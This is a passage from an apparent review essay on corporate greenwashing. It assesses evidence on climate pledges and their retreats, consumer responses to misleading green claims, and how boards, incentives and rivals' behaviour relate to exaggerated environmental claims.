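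Other researchers are more optimistic. Bauer and colleagues found that American companies' emissions fell considerably after a green pledge, especially in dirty industries. Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, report causal evidence that adopting a science-based target leads companies to cut emissions. Bauer and colleagues also found that larger and dirtier companies were more likely to make pledges, even within the same industry, which conflicts with Bolton and Kacperczyk's findings on which companies commit.

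The two teams may have studied different kinds of pledge. Bolton and Kacperczyk used commitments that companies had registered with CDP or SBTi, while Bauer and colleagues used pledges that reached the news. Aldy and colleagues searched newspapers using Bauer and colleagues' language-model instructions, and their results suggest that only a small minority of pledges reach the news. These may be the most substantial ones, since a coal-burning utility's plan to close its plants is more newsworthy than a software company's promise to buy renewable electricity.

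The main difficulty for the optimists is that companies choose whether to set a target, and those that set one may already be planning to cut emissions. Suppose a utility decides in 2019 to close a coal plant in 2023 because gas has become cheaper. In 2020 it announces a target to cut its emissions by 40 percent by 2030, and in 2023 its emissions fall sharply. A study would find that the cut followed the target, although the plant would have closed anyway. Comparing the utility with others of the same size and past emissions would not solve the problem, because neither figure reflects the planned closure.

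Aldy and colleagues show that a company facing a carbon tax could likewise set a "voluntary" target equal to the emissions cut it would make anyway to lower its tax bill. Some companies base the carbon price they use in planning on taxes or permit prices they already face.

Near-term, validated targets therefore help predict which companies will cut their emissions, but the evidence that the targets cause those cuts is much weaker. Prediction may be enough for an investor looking for companies that will become cleaner, but a government that hopes voluntary targets can replace regulation needs evidence that they cause cuts.

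### The retreats of 2024 to 2026

A company that joins SBTi has two years to get a target approved. In 2024, SBTi marked the commitments of 239 companies as removed. Stone's *'Commitment removed'* lists Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble among them. A year later, only 17 of the 239 had obtained SBTi's approval, according to Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*, which cites the media group Trellis.

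The label means that a company missed the deadline for getting a target approved, not that its emissions rose or that it gave up its goals. Some companies switched to other standards, and others waited for SBTi to revise its own. When SBTi removed an earlier group in 2023, the pork producer Smithfield Foods told S&P Global that new requirements for agriculture had made the deadline impossible to meet. Still, these companies had received up to two years of credit for promising to set a target.

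Despite the removals, the number of companies with SBTi-validated targets rose by 40 percent in 2025, according to ESG Dive, and passed 10,000 in January 2026. In June 2026 SBTi published a new version of its net-zero standard. Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published* (2026) describes it as requiring more accountability and transparency from companies, while Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* emphasises that it is also more flexible.

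Banks retreated more abruptly. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 with UN backing, had nearly 150 members at its peak. Members began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. The remaining members voted to end the alliance, and it closed in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). Later that month, a similar group for asset managers stopped requiring members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050.

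Banks that leave a climate alliance don't always drop their targets. *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (Sierra Club, 2025) reports that Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 target and its interim 2030 targets, but the other five major American banks kept theirs. The departures still show how easily a bank can withdraw from a public commitment when the political mood changes. Members had joined to help reach a goal for 2050, and many left within four years.

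Some companies outside fossil fuels and finance have also backtracked on climate targets. Aldy and colleagues note that in 2025 PepsiCo postponed its net-zero target from 2040 to 2050, and that Walmart said it would probably miss its 2025 emissions target. John Lang, who leads Net Zero Tracker, therefore went too far when he said in September 2025 that backtracking was "confined to fossil fuels and their financiers" (quoted in Blavatnik School of Government, 2025).

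Technology companies have a different problem, because they made their pledges before the AI boom. In January 2020, Microsoft promised to become "carbon negative" by 2030, removing more carbon from the air than it emits. Its total emissions in the 2023 financial year were 29.1 percent above their 2020 level, according to its 2024 sustainability report. Scope 1 and 2 emissions had fallen by 6.3 percent, but Scope 3 emissions had risen by 30.9 percent, mainly because the company was building data centres, which take large amounts of steel, concrete and computer chips. The next year's report put the total increase since 2020 at 23.4 percent.

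Microsoft could still meet its target by buying enough carbon removal, so the increase does not prove that the pledge was insincere or that it will fail. But outsiders can already judge its progress, because the company chose a date only ten years away and included its suppliers' emissions. If the pledge had been for 2050 and covered only Scopes 1 and 2, Microsoft could have pointed to falling emissions and a deadline more than 20 years away.

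## Do consumers reward misleading green claims?

Outsiders can follow Microsoft's progress towards its climate target in its annual reports, but a shopper choosing between two detergents has far less information. The shopper will soon learn whether a detergent cleans clothes, but using it will never show whether its ingredients break down harmlessly in rivers. Economists call such a product a credence good, because buyers have to take the seller's word for qualities they can't check themselves.

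When shoppers can't check a product's quality, a false claim about it can earn the same premium as a true one. Suppose shoppers will pay $1 extra for a detergent they are sure is green, and a green detergent costs 40 cents more to make. An honest maker earns an extra 60 cents a bottle, while a maker who only prints the claim earns the full dollar. Now suppose shoppers learn that half of all green claims are false but can't tell which. If they reduce the premium to match those odds, it falls to 50 cents, so the honest maker gains 10 cents and the greenwasher 50. Once 70 percent of claims are false, the premium is 30 cents and the honest maker loses 10 cents on every bottle. Honest makers then have a reason to stop making green detergent, which makes the remaining claims even less trustworthy.

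Consumer demand therefore encourages greenwashing only while shoppers want green products and still partly believe the claims. Delmas and Burbano saw plenty of demand in 2011, citing a forecast that the market for green goods and services would grow from $230 billion in 2009 to $845 billion by 2015.

### How common are misleading product claims?

The most famous figure comes from TerraChoice's *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* (2009), which found that more than 98 percent of products with environmental claims had at least one of seven "sins". Researchers visited 24 large stores in the United States and Canada, recorded every product with an environmental claim, and compared the claims with official guidelines on green marketing. They found 2,219 products with 4,996 claims. The table shows the percentage of the 1,721 products found in American stores that had each sin.

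| Sin | What it means | Share of products |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | Promoting one green feature and ignoring other important harms | 73% |
| No proof | Offering no accessible evidence or reliable certification | 59% |
| Vagueness | Using loose terms, such as "all-natural" | 56% |
| Worshiping false labels | Displaying an image that looks like independent certification | 24% |
| Irrelevance | Making a true but useless claim, such as "CFC-free" where the law already bans CFCs | 8% |
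| Lesser of two evils | Making a harmful kind of product sound green, such as organic cigarettes | 4% |
| Fibbing | Making a false claim | 0% |

The share of outright lies rounds to zero. The 98 percent figure mostly reflects claims that were narrow, unproven or vague, and some of these may have been true. For example, 49 toys and baby products were described as free of the chemical BPA, and all of them failed because none offered certification or verification.

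The test was also very hard to pass. A product failed if any of its claims involved any of the sins, and the average product made more than two claims. In TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010), more than 95 percent of 5,296 products failed. Even among products with the strongest type of independent eco-label, only a little over 30 percent passed. Because most of these products failed too, the overall failure rate is weak evidence of how many companies are trying to mislead people. The share of products with a hidden trade-off also fell from 71.3 to 27.4 percent in a year, which TerraChoice attributed at least partly to a change in how it defined and applied that sin.

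TerraChoice had a commercial interest in the subject because it advised companies on green marketing and ran EcoLogo, one of the eco-labels it accepted as proof. Trellis' *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* criticised the report for not naming the offending products, which left readers unable to judge how serious the sins were. It also criticised TerraChoice for counting Greenlist, a respected programme for removing toxic ingredients from household products, as a sin because its owner, SC Johnson, certified the products itself.

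*Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Commission, reported lower figures. It covered about 2,900 web shop pages and advertisements in 15 countries, selected at random whether or not they made green claims. Assessors judged whether each explicit claim was clear, unambiguous, accurate and easy to verify, and called it potentially misleading if it failed any of these tests. Explicit claims appeared on 35 percent of the pages and advertisements, and potentially misleading ones on 23 percent, or about two-thirds of those with an explicit claim.

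This test was also strict. Assessors flagged even legally required environmental details, such as energy labels, as potentially misleading on 16 percent of the washing machines they examined.

Legal experts then spent about a day on each of 150 claims and judged 80 of them, or 53.3 percent, potentially misleading. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* page quotes this figure in support of new rules, but it doesn't describe European claims in general, because McGuinn and colleagues prioritized claims that the first assessors had already flagged. The experts also sometimes reached opposite verdicts on very similar claims, and they counted some claims as potentially misleading for being vague even after finding them accurate and well supported.

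Regulators' sweeps have similar problems. In November 2020, European authorities had reason to believe that 42 percent of 344 online claims were false or deceptive, but they had picked claims that already looked dubious, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). The Australian regulator's figure of 57 percent is a share of businesses, so a company that made many good claims was still counted if it made one bad one. Calamai and colleagues call the Australian claims misleading, but the regulator used the weaker word "concerning".

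| Survey | What it examined | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| TerraChoice, 2009 | 2,219 products with green claims | Over 98% of products |
| McGuinn and colleagues, first stage | About 2,900 web pages and advertisements | 23% of all, or about two-thirds of those with an explicit claim |
| McGuinn and colleagues, second stage | 150 claims, many already flagged | 53% of claims |
| European authorities, 2020 | 344 claims that looked dubious | 42% of claims |
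| Australian regulator, 2022 | 247 businesses | 57% of businesses |

These percentages can't be compared or used to show a trend, because each has a different denominator and a different test. They all show that vague or hard-to-check claims are common. McGuinn and colleagues' first stage is the best guide to what European shoppers see, because it is the only one that began with a random sample that included products without claims.

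### Do green claims increase sales?

People often say in surveys that they will buy sustainable products and then don't. Kronthal-Sacco, of New York University, and co-authors suggest that this gap may make retailers reluctant to stock such products, so they used barcode data to examine what Americans actually bought in 36 categories of packaged goods from 2013 to 2018. Sales of products with sustainability claims on the package grew faster than sales of conventional products in the same categories.

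A larger study by McKinsey and the data company NielsenIQ reached a similar result. It covered 600,000 American products, with annual sales of $400 billion, from 2017 to mid-2022, according to NielsenIQ's *Consumers care about sustainability*. The researchers controlled for factors such as brand size and price tier. Sales of products with environmental or social claims grew by 28 percent over five years, compared with 20 percent for other products, according to PRmoment's *The ESG Review*. That is about 5.1 percent a year, compared with 3.7 percent.

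The difference is modest, and the claims may not have caused all of it. Companies may put green claims on newer products or those they promote most heavily, and these might have grown faster anyway. The study also comes from two firms that sell advice and data to consumer brands.

*Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026) finds that companies with higher environmental and social ratings sell more in local American markets, and that bad environmental or social news reduces demand. The data cover specific products in each county, so the researchers could compare very similar goods, according to a summary of an earlier version (*Do Consumers Care About ESG?*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The link between ratings and sales was stronger in richer and more Democratic counties, which suggests that shoppers' preferences matter.

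It was also stronger for companies that advertised more. Few shoppers look up a company's rating, so most probably learn about its reputation from advertising and the news. This means companies can exaggerate, especially since Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ratings track companies' disclosures more closely than their emissions.

None of these studies separated true claims from misleading ones. They show that a green image is associated with higher sales, but this is evidence that consumers reward greenwashing only if shoppers can't tell true claims from misleading ones. Greenwashers may even benefit from the gap between what people say and what they buy, because shoppers who want green products but won't pay more for them are more likely to buy an ordinary product marketed as green than one that was expensive to improve.

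### Can shoppers recognise a misleading claim?

Experiments suggest that people punish greenwashing when they see the company's record. In *How Sustainability Ratings Might Deter 'Greenwashing'*, Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Larceneux (2011) found that when a company made claims about its social responsibility, a poor independent sustainability rating lowered people's opinion of the brand, because they doubted that it sincerely cared.

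In *Perceived Greenwashing* (2014), Nyilasy, Gangadharbatla and Paladino varied a company's environmental performance and its advertising, which was green, general or absent. Among their 302 participants, a poor record did more damage to the brand when the company ran a green advertisement than when it ran a general one or none. Participants also thought better of a company with a good record when it did not advertise, which gives honest firms another reason to keep quiet. But the design had nine combinations, so each group had only about 34 people if the researchers divided them evenly.

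Participants in these experiments received information that shoppers rarely have. *Misleading Consumers with Green Advertising?* (Schmuck, Matthes and Naderer, 2018) tested whether people recognise misleading claims in advertisements. False claims made participants suspect greenwashing and like the brand less. Vague claims did not arouse suspicion, even among people who knew or cared a lot about the environment.

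Pictures can mislead people too. In three experiments with French consumers, Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Russell (2015) found that images of nature in an advertisement made a brand seem greener, especially to people who knew little about the product's environmental effects. A figure for the product's environmental performance did not correct the impression among these people, but a figure with a traffic-light label did. McGuinn and colleagues found that 45 percent of pages and advertisements had nature images or green or blue colouring but no explicit claim, although some of these were probably just company colours.

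Companies in the TerraChoice survey almost never made the false claims that consumers punish, but more than half of the products used the vague language that consumers fail to notice. Companies may have learned which claims work, or they may fear legal penalties, which are easier to impose for a provably false claim than for a vague one.

The opinions people give in an experiment also may not match what they buy. A shopper who dislikes an exaggerated claim may still buy the product because it is cheap or familiar. According to a UK government literature review, the impact of misleading green claims seems to depend on the product and the circumstances.

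### Do consumer brands greenwash more than business suppliers?

Delmas and Burbano expect companies that sell to consumers to face more pressure to look green than companies that sell to other businesses, but also closer attention from advertising regulators and activists. Their framework doesn't predict which effect is stronger, either for these companies or for large ones.

Business customers should be harder to fool. A carmaker that buys thousands of tonnes of steel can employ engineers, demand emissions data and write penalties into the contract, so steel is much less of a credence good than detergent. But one exaggerated claim could win a supplier a very large order.

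No study seems to have directly compared claims made between businesses with claims made to consumers. The Öko-Institut's *Inventory of environmental claims*, a European project that ended in 2023, focused on claims between businesses in six industries, including steel, food and textiles. McGuinn and colleagues covered food and clothing sold to consumers. A fair comparison would apply one test to both kinds of claim within the food and textile industries, to avoid comparing claims about very different products.

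### Claims aimed at voters

Some green advertising is meant to influence climate policy rather than sell products. Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, distinguish consumer greenwashing, meant to attract climate-conscious customers, from political greenwashing, meant to prevent costly climate policies by diverting public concern.

Energy companies have reasons to do both. BEUC's *Misleading Environmental Claims in the EU Energy Sector* (2026) describes suppliers that market gas to households as "clean" or "transition-friendly". Kubinec and Mahajan describe a different case, the Empowerment Alliance, an American group whose Facebook page promotes "affordable, reliable, and clean" energy. Investigators found that the organisation behind it was aligned with the gas industry and that its president used to lobby for a gas company. The group has no fuel to sell, so demand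 for green products cannot explain its advertisements.

Kubinec and Mahajan searched 11 million Facebook and Instagram advertisements about social issues, elections and politics, and kept the roughly 1.2 million about climate or the environment. They scored each one by combining keywords, the judgments of six language models, and another model's estimate of whether the advertisement supported climate action. The highest scores were most common among think tanks linked to the fossil fuel industry. Oil companies' subsidiaries had few high scores, probably because they were advertising to retail customers.

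Within the United States, average scores were higher in counties that had more to lose from a move away from fossil fuels, and this association was strongest where fewer people voted Republican. Kubinec and Mahajan suggest that companies want to protect local assets such as wells and pipelines from unfavourable decisions, much as the growing utilities in Kim and Lyon's study wanted permits. But these county characteristics explained only about 4 percent of the variation in scores, and Kubinec and Mahajan describe the results as exploratory.

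The measure also captures much more than greenwashing. One of the ten highest-scoring advertisements reads "Join a group of oil and natural gas lovin' Texans!" It openly supports fossil fuels and makes no claim about anyone's environmental record. Research assistants who read a random sample of 1,000 advertisements judged that only 1.6 percent contained greenwashing.

Part of the result is also circular. Kubinec and Mahajan set up their statistical model to treat "natural gas" as a sign of greenwashing and "fossil fuel" as a sign of its absence, because fossil fuel companies' advertisements often used the first phrase and seldom the second. Advertisers from that industry, and counties with gas wells, would tend to score higher for greenwashing even if the advertisements misled nobody. The study is better evidence that the industry aims political messages at places where it has assets than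 that those messages exaggerate its environmental record.

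## What inside a company makes greenwashing more likely?

Two oil companies can face the same customers, investors and laws, yet only one may exaggerate its environmental record. Delmas and Burbano attribute such differences to how a company rewards, informs and organises its staff, and to how its managers think. Several of these factors can lead to greenwashing even if nobody intends to deceive.

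### Seven ways it can happen

A company that pays its marketing staff for reaching a quota of favourable environmental stories gives them a reason to skip fact-checking or ignore their doubts about a claim. Delmas and Burbano compare this to Eastern Airlines, where rewards for punctuality and penalties for lateness allegedly encouraged staff to falsify maintenance records.

A company's ethical climate is what its staff believe others expect of them when a decision raises a moral question. Staff may believe they are expected to look after themselves, to serve the general good, or to follow principles such as the law or a code of ethics. Delmas and Burbano link self-interested norms to greenwashing and predict less of it where a code of conduct requires truthful communication.

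Poor communication between departments can lead a company to make a false claim without anyone lying. For example, a packaging team might switch to a plastic that is harder to recycle without telling the marketing team, which keeps printing "recyclable" on the label.

Inertia can lead to greenwashing when a leader makes a sincere promise that the organisation is slow to carry out. Delmas and Burbano expect this mostly in large, old companies, and during mergers or changes of chief executive. They suggest inertia may explain why critics accused Bob Dudley, who became BP's chief executive after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, of doing little but talk about safety.

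The other three causes are habits of mind. Narrow framing means making one decision without considering others that depend on it. A manager might approve an announcement about greener products without asking what it would take to make them.

Managers may also give too much weight to the present. Suppose a manager counts any cost or benefit after this year at half its value. Cleaning up a factory next year would cost $10 million and bring in $15 million the year after. Today these feel like $5 million and $7.5 million, so the manager sincerely plans the clean-up and announces it. A year later, the immediate cost feels like the full $10 million but the benefit still feels like $7.5 million, so the manager postpones the work. This can happen every year. A manager who discounted the future at a steady rate would not change course in this way.

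Optimism can lead managers to overestimate what a green claim will earn and underestimate the risk of getting caught, so they may make a claim they know is misleading. Managers can also be too optimistic about their own environmental plans and believe what they say about them.

| Cause | Can it happen without intent to deceive? | Delmas and Burbano's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for publicity | Partly, if staff avoid finding out | Cases of corporate fraud |
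| Self-interested ethical climate | Usually not | Studies of unethical behaviour at work |
| Poor internal communication | Yes | Research on product innovation |
| Inertia | Yes | Research on how organisations change |
| Narrow framing | Yes | Household spending after bad news about income |
| Overvaluing the present | Yes, at least at first | Studies of saving and procrastination |
| Optimism | Yes, if managers believe their own plans | A survey of new entrepreneurs |

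None of the studies in the last column measured greenwashing. These causes also depend on the law, because a company that risks no fine has little reason to pay someone to check its labels.

### Orders, rewards and executives

Blome, Foerstl and Schleper (2017), in *Antecedents of green supplier championing and greenwashing*, tested whether rewards and ethical climate are related to greenwashing itself. They surveyed purchasing managers at 118 companies in Germany with sustainability codes of conduct. They measured greenwashing by asking the managers to rate how far their company's code was mere window-dressing. The managers also rated how strictly the company expected staff to obey superiors, whether senior managers set an ethical example, and whether the company rewarded ethical behaviour and punished unethical behaviour.

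Companies that demanded more obedience greenwashed more, and this link was stronger where companies rewarded ethical behavior and punished unethical behavior. Blome and colleagues suggest that when bosses hand down environmental goals as orders, staff do what looks like compliance, and rewards give them another reason to. Ethical leadership had no significant effect on greenwashing, although companies with more of it made more serious efforts to find suppliers that promote green practices.

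These results suggest that an ethics bonus won't necessarily make a company honest, but the evidence is limited. One manager answered all the questions for each company, so a disgruntled manager might have described the company as both authoritarian and hypocritical. The survey also ran only once and covered only codes of conduct, which are a small part of what companies say about the environment.

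Executive pay tied to ESG ratings could create a similar problem. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ratings track disclosure more closely than emissions, so an executive could earn such a bonus by publishing more data. *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement*, by Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy, cites a study by Frendy and Koike in which variable pay for directors did not reduce greenwashing. That result is weak evidence about ESG bonuses, since variable pay often depends on profits or the share price.

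Overconfidence and narcissism in chief executives are hard to measure separately from the greenwashing they might cause. Researchers who measure these traits by how boastful an executive's public statements are will tend to find the highest scores at companies that also boast about the environment. A better measure would not depend on the company's publicity, such as whether an executive holds on to share options that a more cautious person would cash in.

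### Five studies of boards

Researchers have studied boards of directors much more than marketing departments, probably because companies publish who sits on their boards. The main question is whether independent directors, who have no other significant tie to the company, stop managers from exaggerating. Five studies show how much the answers vary:

- Yu and colleagues applied their score to 1,925 large non-financial companies worldwide from 2012 to 2016.
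- Ghitti, Gianfrate and Palma (2023), in *The agency of greenwashing*, used six measures on the 500 largest American listed companies between 2012 and 2017. One of these counts a company as greenwashing if its ESG rating is above its industry's median in a year when regulators penalised it for an environmental violation.
- Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy followed 1,218 companies in 23 developed economies from 2008 to 2020. They counted a company as greenwashing if its environmental rating rose in a year when it was responsible for serious environmental damage.
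- Cotugno, Ferilli and Palmieri (2026), in *Does Board Gender Diversity Make Firms Less Greenwashed?*, studied 158 listed European companies from 2013 to 2022, using a new measure of greenwashing.
- *Do board characteristics impact greenwashing?* covers listed Chinese companies from 2014 to 2023.

The table shows whether each characteristic went with more or less greenwashing. A dash means that it was not a focus of the study.

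| Study | More independent directors | More women directors | Larger company | Higher profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Less | – | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ghitti and colleagues | More, on five of six measures | More, on two of six | More on one measure, less on another | No significant effect |
| Keresztúri and colleagues | Slightly less | No significant effect | More | More |
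| Cotugno and colleagues | – | Less | – | – |
| *Do board characteristics impact greenwashing?* | Less | Less | – | – |

The number of directors had no consistent effect on greenwashing in the three studies that tested it in several countries or on several measures. Two of them, by Yu and colleagues and by Keresztúri and colleagues, found no significant effect. The third, by Ghitti and colleagues, found opposite effects on two measures of greenwashing.

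### Why independent directors seem both good and bad

In Yu and colleagues' data, having ten percentage points more independent directors on the board was associated with a greenwashing score about 0.09 lower, or 11 percent of a standard deviation. But in Ghitti and colleagues' data, the same difference was associated with a 2.2 percentage point higher chance that a company combined a high rating with a violation. That is a large increase, since only about 10 percent of the observations had this combination.

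Ghitti and colleagues suggest that independent directors want a green reputation because it helps them win seats on other boards. They may also know too little about the company to notice when managers exaggerate.

But the two teams also use ESG ratings in opposite ways. Yu and colleagues treat a company's Asset4 rating as its real performance, so a higher rating lowers its greenwashing score. Ghitti and colleagues treat the rating from Refinitiv, Asset4's successor, as largely a measure of the company's commitments, so on five of their six measures a higher rating tends to make a company look more like a greenwasher.

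Both ratings include governance. Two companies could publish the same data, pollute equally and break the same laws, but one could get a better governance rating for having more independent directors. That company would look more honest on Yu and colleagues' score and less honest on most of Ghitti and colleagues' measures. Ghitti and colleagues' sixth measure, how much three rating agencies disagree about a company, does not automatically increase with a higher rating. It is also the only one of their measures on which independent directors had no significant effect.

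Japanese companies had an average governance rating of 11 out of 100 and South Korean companies 13, compared with 51 for Yu and colleagues' whole sample. Companies in both countries disclosed a lot, so they looked like greenwashers. Japanese boards also had few independent directors at the time. This could have produced much of the worldwide association between fewer independent directors and more greenwashing, even if those directors had no influence on environmental claims.

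The samples also differ in how independent the boards were. In the American sample, 85 percent of directors were independent on average, and most companies were close to that figure. In the worldwide sample, the average was 58 percent, and companies varied far more. Moving from almost no independent directors to a majority could improve oversight, even if adding one more to a board that is already mostly independent does not.

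Keresztúri and colleagues avoid the problem with governance ratings by using only the environmental part of the rating. They also compare each company with itself in other years. They find that going from no independent directors to a fully independent board would reduce the yearly chance of greenwashing by only 1.3 percentage points. When they left out the statistical estimates they had used to fill gaps in the data, the sample shrank from 15,834 observations to 4,587 and the effect disappeared (p = 0.87).

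Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found that independent directors of Chinese companies were more likely to vote against proposals when greenwashing was severe, especially if they had an environmental background. Greenwashing tended to decrease after they did. Directors on boards with entrenched hierarchies were less able to challenge misleading disclosures.

This suggests that a director's expertise and freedom to object may matter more than formal independence. It is another reason why counting independent directors gives inconsistent results, since two boards with the same number may differ greatly in how freely their members disagree.

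### Women on boards

Researchers who link women directors to less greenwashing usually argue that women are more cautious or more likely to question a doubtful claim. Chen and Dagestani, cited by Keresztúri and colleagues, also found less greenwashing at companies with women directors. But the larger international study by Keresztúri and colleagues did not confirm the link, and Ghitti and colleagues found some evidence of the opposite.

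Cotugno and colleagues found that European companies with more women directors had worse measured environmental performance but less greenwashing. They argue that the usual performance measures are misleading. If green talk raises a company's rating, a board that cuts exaggerated claims may lower the rating without making the company any dirtier. This is plausible, but the lower ratings could also reflect worse performance.

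### Companies choose their own boards

Even with a perfect measure of greenwashing, it would be difficult to tell how a board affects it. Suppose newspapers expose a chemical company's misleading claims, and the company appoints two women and three independent directors to restore its reputation. If fines for the old violations arrive the following year, a researcher will see a diverse board at a company with a bad record and may blame the directors. Conversely, if an honest chief executive welcomes independent directors, the researcher may credit them for honesty that preceded them.

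Comparing a company with itself over time does not solve this problem, because the scandal and the appointments both happen at the same company. Cotugno and colleagues also used two-stage least squares, which is meant to isolate board changes unrelated to greenwashing. It works only if the researcher can find something that affects who joins the board but has no other connection to environmental claims.

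A natural experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare companies that had to appoint women under a new quota with similar companies that already met it. They would also need to measure the companies' environmental claims directly, so that the result could not come from a governance rating.

### Owners and foreign listings

Yu and colleagues found lower greenwashing scores at companies where institutional investors, such as pension funds, owned more of the shares. A ten-percentage-point increase in institutional ownership was associated with a score about 0.04 lower. They think this is because institutions monitor companies closely. But the same pattern would appear if institutions preferred to buy highly rated shares, because a high rating lowers the greenwashing score.

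Keresztúri and colleagues tested the related idea that companies greenwash less when investors pay attention to them. Greenwashing was more common when a company's shares had a wider bid-ask spread (the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices), which they interpret as a sign of less attention. But the number of analysts' recommendations and the value of shares traded made no significant difference.

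The result for foreign listings is more consistent. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange had greenwashing scores about 0.14 lower in Yu and colleagues' study, and Marquis and Toffel found that such companies disclosed less selectively. The two teams measured greenwashing differently, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. But the kind of company that lists abroad may already greenwash less, so the stricter rules there may not be the cause.

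Scores were also lower in less corrupt countries, as Yu and colleagues expected, but unexpectedly higher in countries with more political rights. Yu and colleagues suggest that companies in freer countries have more opportunity to lobby and promote a favourable image. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

### Size, profit and the need for money

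Profit could make greenwashing more or less likely. Delmas and Burbano point out that a profitable company can more easily survive a fine or a damaged reputation. But a company short of money has more to gain from looking green if investors or banks then offer it better terms.

Keresztúri and colleagues found more greenwashing when companies had higher revenue and profits. A doubling of revenue was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of greenwashing. The effect of revenue remained when they left out the estimated data, but the effects of profitability and independent directors did not.

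The link with revenue may have little to do with dishonesty. The study's measure combines a better environmental rating with an accident, and growth could make both more likely. A bigger company has more sites where something can go wrong, and the study counts only losses above $100,000. Companies with higher revenue were also more likely to improve their ratings in years when they caused no recorded damage.

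The same problem affects comparisons between industries. Keresztúri and colleagues classified 19 of 47 energy companies as greenwashers at least once, but none of 128 information technology companies. But a software company could make false claims for years without causing the kind of accident the study records, such as an oil spill.

Other evidence on size is inconsistent. Yu and colleagues found no clear effect, perhaps because all the companies they studied were large. Ghitti and colleagues found that larger companies greenwashed less by one measure but more by another, which compares a company's rating before and after an adjustment for scandals. Famous companies attract more news coverage, so the second measure may partly reflect how closely journalists watch them.

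Keresztúri and colleagues cite Xia and colleagues (2023), who found that companies with greater financing needs were more likely to greenwash. Keresztúri and colleagues' own data do not clearly support this, since neither cash flow nor the ability to pay short-term bills had a significant effect. But neither measure is quite the same as financing need, because a healthy company may need a large loan to build a factory, while a struggling one may have stopped investing. Kim and Lyon's study of utilities also suggests that a company short of money may exaggerate or understate its record, depending on whose approval it needs.

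## Do companies copy their rivals' environmental claims?

Companies with very different boards and bonus schemes can make similar environmental claims, perhaps because they watch each other. Delmas and Burbano give the example of UBS, a Swiss bank that adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed it lagged behind its competitors in publicly committing to help limit global warming.

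The report compared the banks' promises, so a bank that had promised less than its rivals could catch up by promising more. But the case doesn't show that UBS exaggerated anything. The report may not have caused the change either, since managers who already wanted a new policy could have commissioned it to help them argue for one.

### Two reasons to copy

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In the first, firms follow others they think know more. In the second, which fits UBS, firms copy rivals to avoid falling behind.

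The first reason matters most when nobody is sure what the rules or customers require. A small furniture maker might copy the phrase "responsibly sourced" from the market leader, assuming that the leader's lawyers have checked it. But any check would have covered the leader's timber, not the small firm's, so the small firm can end up greenwashing without meaning to.

Delmas and Burbano expect both reasons to make green claims spread. As more companies in an industry make them, a brown firm that stays silent stands out more and has more examples to follow.

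### Why copying is hard to prove

In economics, a peer effect is a change in a firm's behaviour caused by comparable firms. Firms in the same industry can behave alike because they face the same events, so similar behaviour isn't enough to show a peer effect.

Suppose three cement makers, Ash, Beech and Cedar, each publish ten environmental claims a year. In early 2025 the government offers cheap loans to green companies. Ash is about to publish its annual report and adds ten claims. Beech and Cedar have just published theirs, so they add ten the following year.

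| Claims published | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Beech | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cedar | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Ash, Beech and Cedar all wanted the loans, and neither Beech nor Cedar has read Ash's report. But the table would look the same if Beech and Cedar had never heard of the loans and had copied Ash, so we can't tell from it which happened. It is similarly unclear whether the banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within months of each other followed one another or reacted separately to the same politicians.

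Firms also influence each other at the same time. Suppose the loans alone would lead each cement maker to add six claims, and each also adds half as many claims as its rivals add on average. Each then adds twelve, six because of the loans and six because of its rivals. A researcher who sees all three add twelve claims might conclude that each firm adds one claim for every claim its rivals add on average, when it adds only half a claim.

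One remedy is to find an event that affects only the rivals. If a court orders only Ash to publish its emissions and Beech then publishes more too, the order could only have affected Beech through Ash.

Another remedy uses overlapping groups of competitors. Suppose the company Ash competes with Beech, and Beech with Cedar, but Ash and Cedar sell different things. If Cedar gets a new owner who likes publicity, any effect on Ash's environmental claims should have come through Beech. This works only if Cedar has no other way to influence Ash, such as through a trade association they both belong to.

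### Close votes at other companies

Cao, Liang and Zhan, in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, used shareholder votes as events that directly affected a company's rivals but not the company itself. Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals about corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as cutting emissions. Whether a proposal gets 50.1 or 49.9 percent is close to chance, so it should be unrelated to the characteristics of competitors of the company holding the vote. In May 2010, for example, shareholders of the power company IDACORP passed a proposal on greenhouse gases with 51.2 percent of the vote, while a proposal on carbon dioxide at the coal company Massey Energy failed with 45.6 percent.

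Cao and colleagues compared the rivals of companies where proposals narrowly passed with those of companies where they narrowly failed. The sample covered 3,452 rivals from 1997 to 2011, identified by how closely companies' product descriptions matched. They measured CSR with KLD's scores for community relations, diversity, treatment of employees and the environment.

A year after the vote, rivals of the companies that had passed a proposal scored 0.16 points higher, or about 38 percent of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger among rivals whose products were more similar to the voting company's. Companies in alliances with the voting company, such as joint ventures, responded similarly, but Cao and colleagues found no such effect on unconnected companies or after votes on other subjects.

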